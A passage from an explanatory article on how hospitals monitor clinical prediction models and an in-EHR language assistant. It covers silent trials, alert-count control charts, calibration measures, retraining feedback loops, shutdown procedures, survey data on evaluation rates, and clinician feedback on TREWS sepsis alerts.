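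Testing a model on past records can also make it look better than it is. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample at 06:00 and the result arrives at 07:40. If the database files the result under 06:00, the test will let the model use it at 06:15, when no one on the ward could have known it.

A silent trial avoids this by running the model on live data while hiding its scores from staff. The hospital needs working data feeds and somewhere to store the scores. It can then find late results, wrong units and faulty code translations. Before any nurse has to answer an alert, the hospital also learns how many to expect.

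The silent trial is also the hospital's last chance to measure the model's accuracy before the model starts to influence care, so the results are worth keeping for as long as the model runs. The trial means a delay of weeks or months in which patients get no benefit from a tool that may work. Given how badly Epic's first sepsis model did when outsiders tested it, I expect most hospitals would find the wait worthwhile.

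### Giving each model an owner

Measurements are useful only if someone is responsible for acting on them. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals with predictive AI held more than one person or body accountable for evaluating it, and 38% named four or five. Two-thirds had a committee or task force specifically for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders, and 41% named IT staff.

Each model should have one named owner, with a deputy, time set aside for the work and the authority to pause the model. Several reviewers may well find more faults than one, but each can assume that another is acting on them. If the number of alerts drops by a third, for example, the committee can assume that IT is looking into it while IT assumes that the department is. Before launch, the owner should write down what would trigger an investigation and what would trigger a pause. These steps guard against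 warnings that nobody follows up, and against models that keep running after the doctor who championed them has left.

Emory Healthcare in Atlanta encourages clinical specialties to govern their own AI, Becker's Hospital Review reports. Nabile Safdar, Emory's chief AI officer, warns that a single committee can become a bottleneck. Tools with certain features, including conflicts of interest and the ability to deal with patients autonomously, go through further review. Governance by specialty suits a tool that only cardiologists use, but a deterioration score that runs on every ward doesn't belong to any one specialty, so the hospital will have to appoint someone to oversee it.

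### Counting alerts

After launch, the cheapest check is to count alerts, because it needs no information about what happened to patients. Suppose a hospital has 500 inpatients a week, and 12% of them, or 60, had an alert in a typical week of the silent trial. The number will vary by chance. A control chart, a method borrowed from factories, sets limits three standard deviations either side of the average:

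$$0.12 \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{500}} = 0.12 \pm 0.044$$

The hospital should therefore expect between about 38 and 82 patients with alerts each week. At the start of week 5, an update breaks the feed for one lab value, and the software starts to fill in a normal result for everyone:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
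| Patients with alerts | 63 | 55 | 61 | 64 | 47 | 44 | 50 | 41 | 46 | 43 | 48 | 45 |

No week falls outside the limits, but every week from 5 to 12 is below average. If nothing had changed, eight weeks in a row would be below average only about once in 256 tries. Under a common rule, such a run counts as a signal, so the owner would learn of the fault in week 12.

Stricter rules would give a signal sooner but cause more false alarms. Even with the outer limits alone, a hospital that charts 20 models every week can expect about three false alarms a year.

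The hospital could have found this fault much faster by counting how often the software fills in a missing value. If that happens for 4% of patients on Monday and 100% on Tuesday, a feed has broken. To make this count, a hospital needs a log of the model's inputs as well as its scores, and it should ask for that log before it buys the model.

### Checking risks against outcomes

Neither count shows whether the alerts are right. For that, the hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes, and one way is to check calibration. A model is well calibrated if about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk go on to have the event. The simplest measure divides the number of events that occurred by the number the model predicted:

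$$\frac{O}{E} = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the predicted risk for patient $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that patient had the event and 0 if not. A ratio of 1 is ideal, but it can hide large errors that cancel out, as in this invented example:

| Predicted risk | Patients | Average prediction | Events expected | Events that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 800 | 2% | 16 | 16 |
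| Medium | 150 | 10% | 15 | 24 |
| High | 50 | 40% | 20 | 11 |
| All | 1,000 | 5.1% | 51 | 51 |

The ratio for all patients is exactly 1. But medium-risk patients had the event 16% of the time instead of 10%, and high-risk patients 22% instead of 40%. The expected calibration error, which averages the gaps across the groups, picks this up:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,|o_k - \bar{p}_k| = 0.8 \times 0 + 0.15 \times 0.06 + 0.05 \times 0.18 = 0.018$$

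In this formula, $n_k$ is the number of patients in group $k$, $N$ the total, $o_k$ the share who had the event and $\bar{p}_k$ the average prediction. The average error is 1.8 percentage points. That looks small because most patients are in the low-risk group, so the owner should also read the table.

A hospital that tracks only the AUC will miss such errors, because the AUC depends on how the model ranks patients, not on the size of the risks it predicts. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that estimates at emergency triage whether a patient will need a bed. The model learned from visits in 2016 and 2017. Over a simulated six years of use, its AUC was 0.875, slightly higher than the 0.860 on the original data, but the average daily error in the number of beds it predicted rose from 0.04 to 7.42 beds.

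Positive predictive value is easier to explain to staff and shows how much of their effort the alerts waste. The hospital should also measure sensitivity, which requires checking for the condition in patients who had no alert. Otherwise the model's owner will see its false alarms but not the cases it misses.

Hospitals also need to break both figures down by age, sex, race and ward, because a model with a good average can still fail one group. The breakdown works only if the outcome measures health. Using cost as the outcome would have revealed no problem with the care-management algorithm that passed over Black patients.

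### When good treatment makes a model look bad

High-risk patients in the calibration table had 11 events instead of 20. The model may have overestimated their risk. Or it may have been right, and the nurses who answered its alerts prevented nine events. If $r$ is the share of patients who would have had the event without help, and $e$ is the share of those events that staff prevent, then the hospital observes

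$$r(1 - e) = 0.40 \times (1 - 0.45) = 0.22$$

The hospital's data are the same in both cases. A manager who assumes the first explanation may raise the threshold or drop the model, which would remove the warnings that kept those nine patients safe.

Outcomes can also make a model look too good, as when an alert prompts the orders that then count as evidence of sepsis.

A hospital can compare current results with those of the silent trial, though the mix of patients may have changed since then. It can also launch the model on a few wards at a time and use the others for comparison. An experienced clinician could read a sample of charts up to the moment of the alert, without knowing what happened next, and judge whether each patient needed attention. Withholding alerts for a random 5% of patients would give the clearest evidence, but this is hard to justify once staff believe that the alerts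 save lives.

Retraining can turn this distortion into a lasting fault. Suppose a model has learned that patients with failing kidneys and low blood pressure often die. It flags them, doctors treat them early, and more of them survive. A new version trained on those patients' records then underestimates the danger of the combination, so the next such patient gets a lower score and perhaps no alert.

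In 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated this with 130,000 intensive care admissions at two institutions. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* identifies them as the Mount Sinai Health System and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. I.M. Matters (2023), a publication for internists, reports that a model predicting death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining. If a model that correctly raises no alert for 80 of every 100 healthy patients loses a quarter of its specificity, it will raise no alert for only 60, and false alerts will double from 20 to 40.

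Models can also interfere with one another. A mortality model that the researchers created after a kidney injury model had been in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When the two ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital needs its inventory of models because the owner of one model may not know that another is changing the care of the same patients.

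These ranges come from a simulation, so they depend on how it represented treatment and its effects, and a real hospital could see much less damage or more. The main conclusion is the title of HealthDay's report, *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023). Retraining did raise the AUC in the bed-prediction study, from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months was no better than every six. But that study only simulated the model's use, so the predictions had not changed anyone's care.

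Vaid and colleagues advise hospitals to track the patients whom predictions affect, as the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains. Each patient's record should store whether an alert went out, who saw it and what they did. Without this information, nobody can later distinguish the patients who were never in danger from those whom the alert saved.

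### Switching a model off

When the owner finds a serious fault, the hospital has to be able to stop the model quickly. This limits the harm from any kind of failure, including failures that no one thought to measure. Stopping a model requires a written procedure, someone on duty who is authorized to use it, and the inventory's list of connected software. A hospital that buys its models should check that it can switch each one off at night without waiting for the developer.

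When a hospital turns off a model, it needs to clear the last scores from the patient list. Otherwise, a nurse may see a green score of 40 that is two days old. The hospital also needs to tell staff that the model is off, because those who barely noticed it won't realize it has gone, and some will take the lack of alerts as a sign that patients are well. Rehearsing the shutdown on one ward would reveal such problems before an emergency.

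Going back to an earlier version of a model is sometimes better than switching it off. The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs its own language model inside Epic. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) report in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* that the hospital records which version produced each answer. Before an update, the team tests the new version on medical exam questions and internal tasks. Selected physicians then use it in real work for a fixed period, and the hospital releases or rejects it on their advice.

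### What hospitals report doing

The best evidence on practice comes from the American Hospital Association's annual IT survey, in which hospitals reported how many of their predictive models they had evaluated on their own data. According to MedTech Dive, Nong and colleagues (2025) found that 61% of the 1,696 hospitals using such models in the 2023 survey had evaluated them for accuracy. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating healthcare AI, reports that only 44% had evaluated them for bias, and that rates were lower at rural hospitals and those in deprived areas.

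The 2024 round, which ran from April to September with a response rate of 51%, also asked about monitoring after launch. Chang and colleagues give the share of hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models:

| Hospitals with predictive AI, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
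| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Market-leading EHR | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other EHRs | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap in accuracy testing between independent hospitals and members of a system is 35 percentage points, up from 22 a year earlier. The gap between small and large hospitals is only 9 points. A small hospital in a system can probably use the system's analysts and patient data from its other hospitals. An independent hospital needs its own analysts and data, and accuracy is harder to test with only 62 cases.

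In total, 79% of hospitals monitored at least a few of their models after launch. Hardly any said they did no monitoring, but 18% answered "don't know". It is worrying that so many couldn't say whether anybody was checking the models.

Everson and colleagues analysed the same survey but included hospitals whose models ran outside the EHR. Among these 1,752 hospitals, 47% had done all three kinds of evaluation for most of their models, and 33% had done none of the three for most. After adjustment, hospitals that had done all three were 12 percentage points less likely than those that had done only one to be already using generative AI rather than planning to use it within a year.

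Hospitals reported all of these figures themselves, and the survey did not define a good evaluation, so a hospital that looked at a developer's chart once could give the same answer as one with a full-time team. The answers also date from before generative AI inside the EHR nearly doubled, and Richwine and colleagues' paper on the 2025 survey gives no evaluation figures. Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, reviewed 22 studies and also found that continuous surveillance was underused.

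Outside pressure may help a little. HIT Consultant (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, launched a certification for responsible use of AI whose standards include monitoring. Certification is voluntary, and the hospitals least able to monitor seem least likely to apply. Meanwhile, federal rules are about to stop requiring EHR developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

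### Relying on the developer's tools

An independent hospital without data scientists will probably use whatever testing tools its EHR developer provides. This may partly explain why customers of the market leader report more testing, though they also tend to be larger and richer. Everson and colleagues think that hospitals' dependence on developers makes the developers' efforts to keep AI safe more important.

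Using these tools is much better than not testing. They are already set up to find each measurement in the record, so each hospital doesn't have to write the same queries. But their settings can make the results misleading. For Epic's first sepsis model, the AUC at Michigan was 0.87 when the evaluation counted predictions made after treatment had begun and 0.47 when it didn't. A tool that counts those predictions by default would give a hospital a precise but misleading result from its own data.

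The hospital should therefore choose for itself what counts as an event, how early a warning must come and which patients to leave out. Once a year, somebody could check 50 charts by hand against the tool's results. This might show, for example, that an alert counted as correct came two hours after the patient was given antibiotics, which the dashboard would not have shown. Hospitals that can't spare anyone could share an analyst, since several are likely to run the same model.

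### Ratings and incident reports

Asking users to report problems costs far less than any of this, and the Brussels hospital tried it. Its assistant answers questions about a patient's record, summarises it and drafts notes. Clinicians can rate each answer, pick a reason such as "omission" and add a comment, and the team reviews the reports every month.

| | Pilot | Routine use |
|---|---|---|
| Period | One month | May to October 2025 |
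| Users | 28 physicians | 1,028 physicians, nurses and students |
| Conversations | 482 | 14,910 |
| Ratings | 47 | 190 |
| Share of answers rated | 5.8% | Under 1% |
| Positive and negative ratings | 25 and 22 | 90 and 100 |

The number of users grew 37-fold, but the number of ratings grew only fourfold. Griot and colleagues suggest that the volunteers in the pilot were unusually keen and knew they were being studied. People on a busy ward also have little reason to rate an answer that seems good enough, and such an answer can still leave something out. The drop in ratings per user therefore doesn't show whether the assistant had improved.

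The ratings that did come in were hard to interpret. One physician gave a thumbs-up, which a simple count would record as a success, but then described how the assistant had failed to report the surgical measurements in a letter. Another reported a hallucination because the assistant had mentioned palliative care, which appeared nowhere in the notes, but added that the team was considering it.

Feedback was most useful for faults that users could recognise from their own knowledge. One report of missing pathology results revealed a mistake in how the hospital had indexed them. A doctor who didn't know the results existed could not have reported them missing.

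Griot and colleagues propose that hospitals also check a sample of conversations and use a second model to look for unsafe answers. The sample need not be huge, because if 1% of answers contain a serious error, a random 300 have a 95% chance of including at least one. That is about 8% of the nearly 4,000 messages the Brussels assistant received each month, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 25 hours a month. The reviewers would need to compare the answers with the chart, since doctors who read only the draft miss most errors. They would also need permission to read conversations about patients, whereas the researchers classified conversations without looking at the assistant's answers, to protect privacy.

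Incident reports have a different weakness, which is that the person writing one may not know a model was involved. Suppose a sepsis model fails to alert and a patient's sepsis goes unrecognised for six hours. The nurse files a report and chooses "delayed diagnosis" and "staffing" from the menus. She saw no alert, so she doesn't mention one, and a search for "AI" won't find her report. If a note drafted by a model causes the harm, the report will probably name the doctor who signed it.

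It would be better for incident-reporting software to attach every score, alert and draft from the patient's previous 24 hours automatically than to add an "AI involved" box, which would help only with the tools staff recognise. An investigator could then see, for example, that a score had stayed at 40 all afternoon, even if nobody on the ward had looked at it.

### An alert that asks for an answer

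The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis model developed at Johns Hopkins University, collected far more feedback than the Brussels assistant. It prompted clinicians to confirm or dismiss each alert in the record as part of assessing the patient. Over two years of use at five hospitals, a doctor or another clinician qualified to treat the patient evaluated 89% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those (Henry et al., 2022).

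This is much better for monitoring than optional ratings. The owner can see within days whether the share of confirmed alerts has fallen from 38% to 20%, or whether one ward has stopped answering. But a confirmation is a clinician's opinion, and the alert she has just read may have influenced it. If the model drifts and clinicians still confirm its alerts, the confirmation rate will stay the same. Each answer also takes time, so a hospital could ask for one only on important alerts.

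TREWS may also have saved lives. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for illness severity, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of about 19%.

That result is encouraging, but the researchers did not randomly assign how doctors responded to alerts. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly because the sepsis is easy to recognise, or because the ward is quiet and well staffed, and such patients might have done better anyway. The adjustment can account only for recorded differences. All 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compares prompt confirmation with slow or absent confirmation and can't show how patients would have done without TREWS. Some of the researchers and the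 university also stood to earn money from a company that licensed the technology.

TREWS identified 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases that Henry and colleagues found in the records afterwards. It raised no alert for the other 18%, nearly 1,800 patients. To find such patients, a hospital still has to search its later diagnoses for sepsis cases without an alert.
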